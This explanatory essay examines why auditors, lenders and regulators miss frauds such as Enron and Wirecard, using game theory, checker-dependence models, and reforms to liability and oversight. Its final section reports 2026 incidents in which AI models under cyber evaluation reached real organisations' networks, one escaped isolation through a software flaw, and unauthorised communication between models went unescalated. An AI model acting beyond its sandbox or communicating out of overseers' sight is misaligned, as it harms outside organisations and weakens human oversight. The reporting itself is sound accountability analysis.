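The game leaves out fees. If asking awkward questions would also lose a checker a client worth 4, its total cost would be 5 and its benefit 4, so it would stay silent even as the only checker. We can therefore separate two of the explanations for gatekeeper failure by seeing what a checker does when it knows it is alone. It should look if checkers fail because they rely on one another, but not if they fail because of fees.

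Liability affects *b*, which includes whatever a checker would lose if the fraud stayed hidden. Being able to blame the auditor lowers *b*. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* (2009) points out that raising the damage from failure makes somebody more likely to act. In the example with five lenders, doubling *b* cuts the chance that nobody writes from 17.7 to 7.4 percent.

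The game also assumes that whoever finds the fraud makes it known, unlike J.P. Morgan, which kept its doubts about WorldCom private.

Gatekeepers also differ in how easily they can check, and the mixed equilibrium then gives an absurd answer. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, imagines three bystanders watching someone drown, only one of whom can swim. In the mixed equilibrium, each non-swimmer is more likely to jump in than the swimmer. Players randomise only if they are indifferent between acting and waiting, and because the swimmer can attempt a rescue easily, he is indifferent only if the others are quite likely to act. But the game also has *N* other equilibria, in each of which one known player always acts and the rest never do. As the economist Thomas Schelling suggested, players might settle on the obvious candidate, here the swimmer.

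Diekmann tested the two predictions on students in Mannheim, using the answers of 301 who had understood the payoffs. In the basic version, a student earned 50 points for acting, or 100 for not acting if somebody else acted and nothing if nobody did.

| Situation | Student whose choice was recorded | Predicted not to act | Did not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair, equal costs of 50 | Either | 50% | 39% |
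| Five people, equal costs of 50 | Any | 84% | 72% |
| Pair, costs of 10 and 50 | The one with cost 10 | 50% | 5% |
| Pair, costs of 10 and 50 | The one with cost 50 | 10% | 81% |
| Five people, one with cost 40 and four with 50 | The one with cost 40 | 99% | 70% |
| Five people, one with cost 40 and four with 50 | One of those with cost 50 | 80% | 44% |

In the pairs with very unequal costs, the students behaved as Schelling would expect, not as the mixed equilibrium predicts. But in a group of five, a small advantage was not enough to single anyone out, and the student who had it did the job less often than the others.

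With equal costs, students in fives acted much less often than students in pairs, but more often than predicted. If we multiply the individual rates of not acting, nobody would have acted in 15 percent of pairs and 19 percent of fives, compared with predictions of 25 and 42 percent. With only about 30 students in each condition, the difference between 15 and 19 percent could be due to chance. The students were never matched with real partners. So the experiment supports the claim that individuals act less often in larger groups, but is weak evidence that larger groups fail more often.

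Other assumptions can reverse the effect of group size. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) assumes that the burden of acting falls as more people act. A larger group can then be more likely to succeed if that burden is low enough. This might have applied to Tricolor's lenders if they had shared the work of comparing vehicle numbers. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, assumes that players dislike not knowing the odds of what others will do. In her model, success may become less likely as a small group grows, but it is certain in larger groups, where some people always volunteer.

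### How much a second checker adds after the first has missed

Even if every checker looks, their misses may not be independent. In a nuclear power plant, for example, safety can depend on an operator reopening a valve and on a colleague noticing if he forgets. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, proposed five levels of dependence between one human error and the next.

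*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) sets out the formulas from the handbook's final edition, published in 1983. Each formula gives the share of the first checker's misses that the second will also miss. This share is a weighted average of *k*, the share of errors a checker misses when working alone, and 1. It equals *k* if the checkers are independent and 1 if the second always repeats the first's mistake.

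| Dependence | Weight on repeating the mistake | Formula | Second misses, if *k* = 10% | Both miss, if *k* = 10% | Three in a row miss, if *k* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | *k* | 10% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Low | 5% | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% | 1.2% |
| Moderate | 14.3% | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| High | 50% | (1 + *k*)/2 | 55% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Complete | 100% | 1 | 100% | 10% | 20% |

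The last column applies the formula at each step to the three checkers from the start of this section. Under high dependence they miss 7.2 percent of frauds, nine times as many as simple multiplication gives. Three checkers still never do worse than one here, because dependence can at most make an extra checker useless. Adding a checker does harm only if it reduces the effort that checkers put in.

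Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels of dependence with a man checking his own tax return. Dependence is high if he adds a column of figures from top to bottom both times. It is low if he adds upwards the second time, though he may still misread a 3 as an 8 both times. If he waits a day, the two sums are practically independent, but he will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way again. The level therefore depends on the kind of error as well as on who is checking.

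The handbook's advice about checkers is pessimistic. Swain and Guttmann estimated that an ordinary check with a written list misses 10 percent of errors. They assumed high dependence between successive checkers and told analysts to count on a second checker missing half of the errors the first one missed, and to give no credit for a third on routine work. They rated supervisors even lower. An operator forgets a single spoken instruction only about once in 1,000 times, so supervisors seldom check. In 90 percent of the cases where an operator does forget, the supervisor goes on believing the job is done.

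In an older experiment described in the handbook, the gains from repeated inspection shrank. Inspectors from an electronics plant found 45 percent of defects on the first inspection and about another 15 percent on each of the next two, or 75 percent in all. Three independent inspections at the first rate would have found 83 percent. After the sixth inspection they found essentially nothing more. Some defects are probably harder to see, and this alone makes misses overlap even if the inspectors work separately. Suppose half of all frauds are so crude that everyone catches them, while each checker misses 40 percent of the rest. Each checker misses 20 percent overall, but three together miss 3.2 percent, instead of the 0.8 percent they would miss if their errors were independent.

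Swain and Guttmann also considered the idea that people work less carefully when they know somebody will check them, so that a plant might be safer without the checker. They called this a misconception and knew of no such case in the work they covered. They argued that if the checker catches 90 percent of errors, the operator must become ten times as careless before the checker does any harm. That is convincing for such a good checker, but if the checker catches only half the errors, as they assumed for a second checker, the people before him need only become twice as careless. In the Berlin experiments, pairs who expected no individual feedback did about as well as one person. The evidence that an extra checker can add nothing is stronger than the evidence that one makes things worse.

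The numbers in the table rest more on judgement than on measurement, as Swain and Guttmann said of much of their handbook. Yang and Park found no documented basis for the weights, which engineers have used unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park estimated some weights from student operators starting up a simulated reactor, and got values from about 20 to 100 percent. One of the 100 percent values comes from a single student who failed two steps in a row. Every pair of steps in their published example includes at least one double failure, which makes low values unlikely. They also studied one person's successive actions rather than two people checking each other.

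In 2021 the NRC published a newer model that accounts for how a first failure changes the situation in which people take the next action. Watson and Sides observe in *Check Mate* that high-hazard industries trust two-person and independent checks despite a lack of evidence for them. The formulas are useful for showing how quickly the benefit of a second checker shrinks, but nobody should use them to calculate a bank's error rate.

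### Evidence that deceives everyone at once

Swain and Guttmann's taxpayer might also hire a firm to prepare his return. If he gives the firm false but believable records, its calculations will be wrong no matter how carefully it does them. Harrow's PDF similarly misleads everyone who reads it.

Suppose that with probability *r* a forged document is good enough to defeat every check based on it. Otherwise the forgery has some visible flaw, and each of *N* checkers independently misses it with probability *m*. The chance that all of them miss it is then:

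*r* + (1 − *r*) × *m*^*N*

Adding checkers shrinks only the second term, so the total can never fall below *r*. If *r* is 5 percent and *m* is 20 percent, one checker misses 24 percent of forgeries, two together miss 8.8 percent, three miss 5.8 percent, and five miss 5.03 percent. The fourth and fifth checkers together lower the miss rate by less than one percentage point.

Changing what one of the checkers examines helps far more. Suppose the third checker writes to the bank instead of examining the PDF, and that this also fails 20 percent of the time, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the forgery. All three checkers then miss the forgery about 1.8 percent of the time (8.8 percent × 0.2). But if the finance director supplies the bank's address, the floor of 5 percent returns.

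Multiplying error rates can badly understate the risk when checks have a common source, as a nuclear example from the handbook shows. A technician has to calibrate three instruments with one piece of test equipment. If his mistakes were independent, each with a chance of 1 in 100, he would get all three wrong once in a million times. But if he set up the test equipment wrongly, all three would be wrong unless he noticed. Swain and Guttmann put the chance of a bad setup at 1 in 100. They thought that having to change the second instrument as well as the first would make him suspicious nine times in ten, which leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance that he gets all three wrong.

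*r* depends on the checker as well as the forger. EY accepted the trustee's letters, but if it had asked OCBC directly, Wirecard would have had to corrupt or impersonate the bank to avoid detection. A checker who blames a brilliant forgery should therefore also have to explain why he relied on a document that could be forged. But *r* changes once checkers change their habits, as the disowned letters from the Philippine banks showed.

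### Finding out which remedy would help

To address the volunteer's dilemma, a named person or firm must be responsible for obtaining the evidence, so that they cannot claim to have left it to someone else. To reduce dependence, the second checker should work from a separate copy of the records and reach an answer before seeing the first checker's. The second checker should also come from another team if both would otherwise have had the same misleading training. When both rely on a common source, they need a different kind of evidence, from someone the company does not control.

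A remedy achieves little if it addresses the wrong problem. Naming an owner or putting people in separate rooms will not help when they are all reading Harrow's PDF, and a rule that somebody should write to the bank fails if each lender expects another to do it.

A bank that plants false payments to give its checkers feedback can also use those payments to test which problem it has, by changing one condition at a time.

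| What the bank does | If effort is the problem | If dependence is the problem | If a common source is the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs what each checker opened | Some opened nothing | All opened the right records | All opened the same false record |
| Tells one checker that nobody else will look | Misses fall | Little change | No change |
| Hides the first checker's answer from the second | Little change | Misses fall, unless both share a misunderstanding | No change |
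| Gives one checker an outside record | Little change unless he opens it | May help if it shows the result in another form | Misses fall |

Counting the errors that both checkers missed would show how strong the dependence is. Suppose the bank plants 1,000 false payments and the first checker misses 100. If the second checker misses 10 percent when working alone, he would miss about 10 of those 100 if their errors were independent. If he misses 55, Yang and Park's method gives a weight of (0.55 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 50 percent, which matches the handbook's level for high dependence.

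In a joint miss, the second checker may have stopped looking when he saw his colleague's approval, or he may have looked and made the same mistake. This count alone can't show which happened, but the log of what he opened would. Unusually, the Revlon records show both that Raj reviewed the entry and what he believed about it. For most of the other failures, outsiders know who signed but not what each signer examined before signing.

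## Reforms after Enron and Wirecard, and what they changed

Lawmakers usually have to respond to a scandal before anyone has worked out what each signer examined. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, less than eight months after Enron's bankruptcy, and Germany adopted its main reform law, known as FISG, within a year of Wirecard's. Each law combines measures against different faults. Some make a particular body responsible for checking, some raise the standard of evidence, and others make checkers less dependent on the companies that pay them. This mix makes the results hard to judge. If reported fraud fell after 2002, the cause could have been any of the Act's measures, fear after Andersen's collapse, or fraudsters getting better at hiding.

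### Making somebody look

Sarbanes-Oxley requires the SEC to review each listed company's filings at least once every three years. Congress also authorised $776 million for the SEC in 2003, when the administration had asked for $469 million, according to *The Enron Collapse* (Jickling, Jackson and colleagues, 2003).

The three-year limit would not have saved Enron, because the SEC was already working to a three-year cycle and its next review of the company was not due until after the bankruptcy. A less noticed part of the same provision might have helped more, because it requires the SEC to consider a company's size and share-price volatility when scheduling reviews, and Enron's size would have favoured an earlier one. But reviewers would still have been reading filings, and much of Enron's fraud did not show in them. The rule's separate effect is unknown because it covered every listed company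 at once, leaving no comparison group.

FISG ended the division of work between FREP, the private panel, and the regulator BaFin, which has done all of it since January 2022. BaFin can demand information from auditors and other outsiders, search premises with a judge's permission, and announce that it is examining a company. The law also restricts BaFin employees' private trading.

This removes the deadlock between the two bodies, but it does not fix the other problem ESMA found, which was that BaFin's accounting team had missed relevant newspaper articles. A single authority can also miss articles, though it can no longer say that another body was responsible for them. A few years without a discovered fraud in Germany would not show whether the reform works, because fraud could still be going undetected.

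### Hearing from the bank

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator created by Sarbanes-Oxley, rewrote its standard on confirmations, AS 2310, in 2023. Under the old version, auditors were expected to write to customers who owed the company money, but not to confirm its cash. Now, when a third party holds the cash, the auditor must either obtain a confirmation or get the information by directly accessing the records of a knowledgeable outside source. The auditor must also choose the balances to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies itself, and cannot hand these steps to the client's internal auditors.

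Harrow's auditor could not have accepted the finance director's PDF under this standard. Wirecard is a harder case. American standards did not govern its audit, but even if they had, the trustee that confirmed the balances to EY was also an outsider. The standard helps only if the auditor asks who has the money, because an auditor could follow the wording of a rule about third parties and still write to the wrong one.

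AS 2310 first applied to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, so most companies have been audited under it once. It is too soon to measure the standard's effect, and its most useful effect, deterring finance directors from inventing bank balances, would leave no evidence.

A newer proposal, on comfort letters, would move in the other direction. In these letters, an auditor may tell underwriters that nothing has come to its attention to suggest that, say, a company's debt has risen since its last accounts. The auditor can currently do this only for dates less than 135 days after the last figures it audited or reviewed. In November 2026 the PCAOB proposed extending that period to the company's next filing deadline. Legal 500's *PCAOB Proposes Update Rules Related To Auditor Comfort Letters* (2026) explains that the gap could reach 274 days if the SEC also lets companies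 report twice a year instead of quarterly.

The PCAOB made the proposal because underwriters may refuse to sell securities without the letter, which would shut companies out of the market for months. But the proposal gives underwriters a letter for those months without requiring any new evidence, and an auditor's statement that nothing has come to its attention becomes less reliable as time passes since it last looked. Judge Cote's WorldCom ruling that such a letter cannot establish diligence by itself would matter more if the proposal passes.

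### Consulting fees and changes of auditor

Sarbanes-Oxley bans auditors from selling certain consulting services to the companies they audit and requires the client's board to approve others. It also gives the board's audit committee, not the managers, the job of hiring, paying and dismissing the auditor. A separate agreement in December 2002 covered analysts, the group with the worst conflicts of interest at Enron. Investment banks agreed to make their analysts independent of their banking business and to pay about $1 billion in fines.

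If the ban had removed all of Andersen's consulting for Enron, it would have roughly halved the firm's income from this client. That would have reduced the temptation to go easy on Enron, but the remaining $25 million a year was a lot to lose, and it would still have come from the company being audited. Having the audit committee appoint the auditor helps when the committee wants to hear bad news, but Enron's did little about Andersen's repeated warnings.

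A more drastic remedy is to make companies change their audit firm. The American law requires only a new lead partner every five years and lets the firm stay. FISG makes listed companies change firms after ten years and ended the extensions that German law had allowed. Wirecard would have reached that limit at about the time it became insolvent.

The argument for changing firms is that a new auditor has no past opinions to defend and has good reason to expose its predecessor's mistakes before it becomes responsible for them. But a new auditor knows the company less well, and managers who know the date of the change can prepare for it.

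The best evidence came by accident. In 2002 Andersen's indictment destroyed the firm and forced all its clients to find new auditors while investors, regulators and the press were looking hard at anything Andersen had signed. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the episode to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. Their reasoning runs as follows:

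1. Assume that Andersen's clients had been committing fraud about as often as other companies.
2. Assume that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud already under way at those clients. The rate found there is then the true rate for everyone.
3. Divide the rate found at other companies by this true rate. The result is the share of frauds that people detect in normal times.

To take invented figures, if investigators found fraud at 9 percent of Andersen's former clients and 3 percent of other companies, the detected share of fraud would be one third. The study reports roughly that share, and estimates that 10 percent of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The detected share depends on what counts as fraud, which in the study includes some alleged misconduct. It is 29 percent for frauds that auditors found, 34 percent for corrections of accounts that went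 beyond clerical errors, 47 percent for securities fraud in general and 52 percent for cases in which the SEC took accounting enforcement action.

The second assumption is surely too generous, since even close scrutiny misses some fraud. That alone would make the estimate of hidden fraud a minimum, but the first assumption could make it too high. If Andersen attracted unusually dishonest clients, or tolerated more dishonesty from them, the comparison exaggerates how much fraud goes undetected elsewhere. The researchers adjusted for industry, region and other differences, but nobody can directly measure how honest the two groups of clients were in 2001.

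The study offers encouraging but inconclusive evidence for rotation. New auditors found more than the old one had, but they knew that the whole market suspected their predecessor. A firm that takes over a client through routine rotation in year ten has no such warning.

The same estimate bears on whether Sarbanes-Oxley was worth its cost. The University of Toronto's Rotman School, where Dyck teaches, says the act would pay for itself even if it cut fraud by only 10 percent. This is a break-even figure and doesn't show how much fraud fell, or whether it fell at all.

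### The PCAOB in late 2026

Before 2002, American accountants largely disciplined themselves. Now the PCAOB, supervised by the SEC, inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can punish them. Some evidence suggests that inspection works. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors whose governments let the PCAOB inspect them with those whose governments refused. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of managed earnings. These results don't show how many frauds were caught, but few other parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act offer such a natural comparison.

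In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the idea. In August 2026 the board announced that it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). On 30 September a federal court in Washington ruled for the board in a suit arising from disciplinary proceedings against two anonymous auditors (Plotnick, 2026, *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*). In November the board set up five specialist enforcement units, which *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (Prickett, 2026) describes as a way to strengthen its investigations.

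A change in how the PCAOB inspects audit firms may matter more than any of this. Its chair, Jim Logothetis, wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on each firm's system of quality control. On 2 November the SEC approved amendments to QC 1000, the rule that requires firms to design such systems and report on them every year, according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*.

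Inspecting a firm's system can reveal a flaw that could spoil hundreds of audits, whereas inspecting a file reveals only what went wrong in that file. But an inspector needs the file to see whether anyone wrote to the bank. A reviewer who looked only at the hospital's system would have rated the nurses in Westbrook's study highly, though they almost never checked independently. The new approach seems safe only if inspectors keep opening enough files to test what the firms report about themselves.

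### Dividing the blame

All these rules tell gatekeepers or regulators what to do. Another approach is to make gatekeepers pay when a fraud succeeds and let them decide how to prevent it. This is harder when there are several gatekeepers. In *Multiple Gatekeepers*, Tuch argues that each one's power to deter fraud often depends on what the others do. He compares them with joint tortfeasors, people whose combined conduct causes a single injury.

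Courts have two main ways of dividing damages in such cases. Under proportionate liability, each wrongdoer pays only its share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any one of them, which helps if the others are bankrupt. American law uses both. In most private suits for securities fraud, a 1995 act limits defendants to their share unless they knowingly broke the law, in which case they can owe the whole amount.

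Suppose that investors in Harrow stand to lose 100, and that any one of five gatekeepers could prevent this by spending 30 on an investigation. If a court will divide the loss equally, each gatekeeper expects to pay 20, so none of them spends the 30, even if it is certain that nobody else will. If the investors can collect all 100 from the auditor, the auditor investigates. But if the auditor can then recover the other four's shares, it again expects to pay only 20 and has no reason to investigate.

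Now suppose that no gatekeeper can find the fraud alone, as with Tricolor's rival lenders. Two banks each hold one of the two lists that together would expose a double pledge. Preparing a list for comparison costs each bank 30, and each will owe 50 if the fraud succeeds. Both gain if they compare lists. But a bank that expects the other to refuse would spend its 30 for nothing and still owe the 50, so it refuses too. Raising the damages to 500 each does not change this, because higher liability does not give either bank the other's list. This is a good reason for Tuch to favour reforms that compel gatekeepers to cooperate.

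Germany's FISG modestly increased auditors' liability. It raised the cap for ordinary negligence at a listed company from €4 million to €16 million, which is still less than 1 percent of the amount missing at Wirecard. It also removed the cap for gross negligence, a larger change because the audit regulator APAS reportedly found parts of EY's work grossly negligent. Both changes cover an auditor's liability to the company it audited, not to deceived shareholders.

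### Strict liability with a limit

Two American law professors have proposed going much further. In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), Frank Partnoy suggested removing the due diligence defences. A gatekeeper, however careful, would owe investors a percentage of whatever the company paid in a settlement or judgment. The gatekeeper could negotiate the percentage with the company, above a legal minimum, and would have to publish it. John Coffee later proposed a similar rule, but limited the gatekeeper's liability to a multiple, such as ten times, of the highest annual revenue it had recently received from the client.

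Both proposals would make the auditor an insurer of the accounts it signs, so courts would no longer have to work out, years later and at great expense, whether the auditor had acted reasonably. Both men also think that reputation alone fails. Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, treats reputation as an asset that a rational firm will use up when that earns more than preserving it.

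They disagree about the limit. Partnoy gives the average settlement of an American securities class action in 2002 as $24.3 million and the average annual audit fee as $1.3 million, and he gives 5 percent as a possible minimum. The second row below combines the largest settlement he mentions, by Cendant, with the audit fee Enron paid Andersen.

| Fraud | Company pays investors | Ten times the audit fee | 5 percent of the payment |
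|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $24.3 million | $13 million | $1.2 million |
| Very large | $3.5 billion | $250 million | $175 million |

Partnoy argues mainly that liability should grow with the harm. Between the two rows, the harm and the percentage measure both rise 144-fold, while the revenue measure rises only 19-fold. He objects that an auditor facing a revenue multiple would take too little care over large frauds and too much over small ones. He is right about large frauds, but his point about small ones holds only if the auditor must always pay the full multiple. If the multiple is a ceiling, as he describes it elsewhere in the article, an auditor would never owe more than the harm.

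His other objections are practical. Somebody would have to decide whether "revenue" includes consulting, and including it would have raised Andersen's limit at Enron from $250 million to $520 million. A revenue cap also makes it awkward for an auditor to charge more to a client it suspects, because every extra dollar in fees adds ten dollars to what the auditor might owe. Auditors sometimes have suspicions they can't prove. Ernst & Young, for example, received warnings about false profits at HealthSouth, an American healthcare company, nearly a year before the scheme came out.

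Coffee worries that nobody would bargain for a high percentage. Only four large audit firms remain and they have little reason to compete on liability, investors ignore such details during a boom, and managers who plan to take risks with the accounts would prefer an auditor with little to lose. Partnoy replies that a published number is easier to notice than a footnote and might help smaller firms win business, but he concedes the point about managers and therefore wants a legal minimum. The table suggests that a 5 percent minimum would be weak, because on an average fraud the auditor would pay less than one year's audit fee.

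Critics of strict liability usually object that gatekeepers would quit or overcharge. Partnoy agrees when the liability is unlimited, which he thinks would make gatekeeping unprofitable. Coffee feared that even liability for a percentage of the loss could bankrupt a gatekeeper. Ten percent of a $50 billion fall in a company's market value would be $5 billion. Partnoy answers that companies pay investors only a fraction of such falls, and that a gatekeeper could reinsure the excess. He is right about most cases, but Citigroup alone had already agreed to pay $2.575 billion over WorldCom when he wrote.

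Overcharging is harder to dismiss, because an auditor that cannot tell honest clients from dishonest ones will charge them all for the average risk, and the honest ones will pay too much. With four firms left, governments would also be reluctant to let a judgment destroy one, which weakens the threat that any liability rule depends on. Congress has adopted neither proposal, so the debate relies on argument and settlement figures, with no record of how auditors behave under such a rule.

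### Asking gatekeepers to speak up

A gatekeeper that becomes suspicious can resign quietly, which protects it but doesn't warn the others. Since 1995 American auditors have had to report illegal acts to the SEC if the client does not respond properly, but they have made few such reports. *Beyond Liability* (Cunningham, 2007) cites Coffee's two explanations, that there were few real problems or that auditors found self-interested reasons to stay silent. It adds a more charitable one, that auditors may get the problem corrected first, so that nothing remains to report.

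The legal scholars Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels would require gatekeepers to report even mere suspicions to a regulator, as banks must do with possible money laundering. A gatekeeper that reported would gain immunity from suits over the information. In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, Tuch points out that if courts read this immunity narrowly, an underwriter that reports a suspicion has put on record that it saw a red flag, and must then investigate harder than if it had noticed nothing. If they read it broadly, the underwriter can report and stop investigating. He supports the proposal anyway and would extend it by having gatekeepers on the same deal share information, since each may know too little to become suspicious alone.

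Cunningham thinks the law relies too much on threats. An auditor that shows it can detect fraud risks a lawsuit each time it fails to, so the profession has long resisted taking responsibility for detecting it. He proposes paying gatekeepers that perform well, and cites psychological research suggesting that rewards can produce a more lasting commitment to the rules than punishment does.

The diagnosis is persuasive, but a reward is difficult to design. Paying auditors for each fraud they find would not reward them for fraud that their reputation deterred, and might tempt them to let a small fraud grow. It could also lead to false alarms about sound companies. A bonus would fix the problem of Harrow's PDF only if it led the auditor to consult a better source.

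### Two firms, one signature page

For decades, France has required companies that publish group accounts to appoint two audit firms, which sign a joint opinion. In principle, this protects against a single captured or careless auditor, because a briber would need to win over both firms and each could catch the other's mistakes.

In practice the two firms divide the work and review each other's files. If Harrow had two auditors and each took half the bank accounts, only one would deal with the foreign bank. The other would review that firm's file, and if the file contained the PDF, the second signature would add very little assurance.

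Deng and colleagues (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, built a model showing how joint audits can weaken audit evidence. Each firm pays for its own testing, but the results protect both, so each is tempted to leave testing to the other. The danger arises when a large firm is paired with a small one. The logic is the same as for five gatekeepers sharing damages. If a further test costs 3 and lowers the expected cost of a wrong opinion by 5, a sole auditor will run it, but a joint auditor that bears half the cost of a wrong opinion will skip it because the test would save that firm only 2.5.

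The French evidence cannot settle the matter because the companies all have two auditors, so there is no single-auditor group to compare them with. In *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement*, Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen (2009) could compare only different pairs of auditors. They found fewer signs of inflated profits when one auditor was among the four largest firms, and fewer still when both were. This fits Deng's warning about mismatched pairs, but it may only mean that large firms audit better, or that cautious companies hire them.

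André and colleagues (2016) compared countries instead, in *Are Joint Audits Associated with Higher Audit Fees?* They found that large French companies paid more for their audits than British and Italian ones, with no matching improvement in the quality of their reported earnings. This is suggestive at best, because France differs from Britain in much besides its audit rules. Nobody has shown that two French auditors catch more large frauds than one would.

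### Who finds the frauds

Most of these reforms assume that auditors and securities regulators should be the ones to find fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to see who had exposed them. Investors, the SEC and auditors mattered less than employees, journalists and industry regulators. Access to information and financial rewards both made people more likely to come forward. Concern for reputation had little effect, except on journalists covering large cases, which is evidence against the theory that gatekeepers protect investors to preserve their own reputations.

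An employee such as Sherron Watkins at Enron doesn't need a confirmation letter to spot false records, because she works where the records are made. She also has more to lose than an auditor does. Sarbanes-Oxley protected such employees from retaliation but did not pay them. In 2010 Congress let the SEC give informants 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. This reform fits the evidence better than most of the rules for auditors do.

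The study covers only exposed frauds, and later work by the same researchers suggests that these may be a minority. It also undercounts what auditors achieve, because it omits frauds they stopped by making clients correct their books before publication.

Tips were also the most common way of detecting fraud in *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), which draws on 2,402 cases from 143 countries. Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* reports that tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds and that a typical fraud had run for 12 months before it was discovered. Tips exposed almost three times as many frauds as internal audit, the next most common method, and 55 percent of the tips came from employees, according to CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*. Employees'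 tips therefore exposed about 24 percent of all the cases.

Most of these cases differ from Wirecard's because the typical offender was stealing from an employer, not deceiving its shareholders. The median loss was $104,000, but a few enormous cases raised the average to $1,457,000. The association's members chose which of their own investigations to report, so the sample leaves out frauds that nobody noticed and those that a company dealt with privately. The survey found smaller losses and quicker detection at organisations with anti-fraud controls. The controls may be the reason, but well-run organisations are probably more likely both to install them and to listen when an employee reports something odd.

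## AI safety tests that reached real systems in 2026: who was to check the isolation

Companies that develop AI models also hire outside firms to examine their products. Between January and July 2026 one of these firms, Irregular, ran security tests on machines that should have had no internet connection but did. During the tests, models from four of its customers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, reached the systems of real organisations. Some of these cases went unnoticed for months. They involve far less money than Wirecard, and nobody seems to have lied, but the check that failed was unusually simple, because it only required somebody to close a network connection and somebody to confirm that it was closed.

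### What a cyber evaluation is

A cyber evaluation measures how well an AI model can break into computers, so that its developer knows what misuse to guard against before releasing it. One common form is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the tester hides a secret in a made-up company's network and tells the model to retrieve it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes running thousands of simulations or more before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours.

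The test network needs to be isolated because the model's task is to attack. The developer also switches off the safeguards that block attacks in the released product, since they would hide what the model can do. If the network is connected to the internet, the model can reach real companies. Testers sometimes allow internet access deliberately, because real attackers have it and a test without it is less realistic. The developer and the tester therefore have to agree before each test whether the model should have internet access.

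A test involves up to three parties: the developer that supplies the model, the testing firm that designs the scenario and builds the network, and a hosting provider that runs the machines. Irregular, the testing firm in this case, also hosted the environment, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, which relays a CNBC report. Neither Irregular's account nor Anthropic's mentions a separate hosting company that should have checked the connection.

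### Anthropic's four cases

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw. This failure was different from the open connection at Irregular, but the disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day Anthropic had found three cases in which one of its Claude models had reached a real organisation during one of Irregular's tests, the earliest in April. It notified Irregular on 27 July and published its findings three days later. The two affected organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

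Anthropic had told the model in its instructions that there was no internet access. It blames the discrepancy on "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", and says neither firm knew about the faulty configuration. It also lists checks by the two firms that could have helped: testing every route to the internet before starting, watching the logs while the tests ran, and reading the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic does not say which firm was supposed to do these checks.

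In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs, and whether anyone at either firm had seen unusual traffic before 23 July. He had reason to ask, because OpenAI had just admitted that one of its teams saw unauthorised communication between models in late May and that nobody escalated it. Casar had put the same question to Anthropic in August, and he wrote that its reply did not address it.

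He also complained that Anthropic had not said whether the three cases were the only ones. That month Anthropic disclosed a fourth, from January 2026. Its first search, which relied on an AI system, had missed the case because it skipped a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August, about seven months after the case, because it was gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

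Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity. This is reassuring, but Anthropic was again checking its own records, and it used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage had flagged.

### Three more customers

OpenAI, Meta and Google seem to have learned of their cases from Irregular. After working with one customer on the problem, Irregular disabled the faulty evaluation and reviewed its logs. It told OpenAI on 29 July, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). That was two days after Anthropic notified Irregular.

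| Developer | When the test ran | Who found the breach | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three cases | From April 2026 | Anthropic | Up to about three months |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January 2026 | Anthropic | About seven months |
| OpenAI | Unclear | Apparently Irregular | Unknown |
| Google | May 2026 | Apparently Irregular | Two to three months |
| Meta | Early July 2026 | Apparently Irregular | About three weeks |

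OpenAI gave much the same explanation as Anthropic, that a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test machines online. In early August Meta also blamed a misconfiguration and said it had heard about the problem from Irregular. Meta's security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of the model's activity. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google was the last of the four, confirming in September that its Gemini model had reached three companies' systems in May.

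News reports of Meta's and Google's statements do not say who was supposed to verify the isolation or what either company had assumed about it. Each may have taken Irregular's word, run a check that missed the fault, or never considered the question, so calling these two cases failures of reliance would be a guess.

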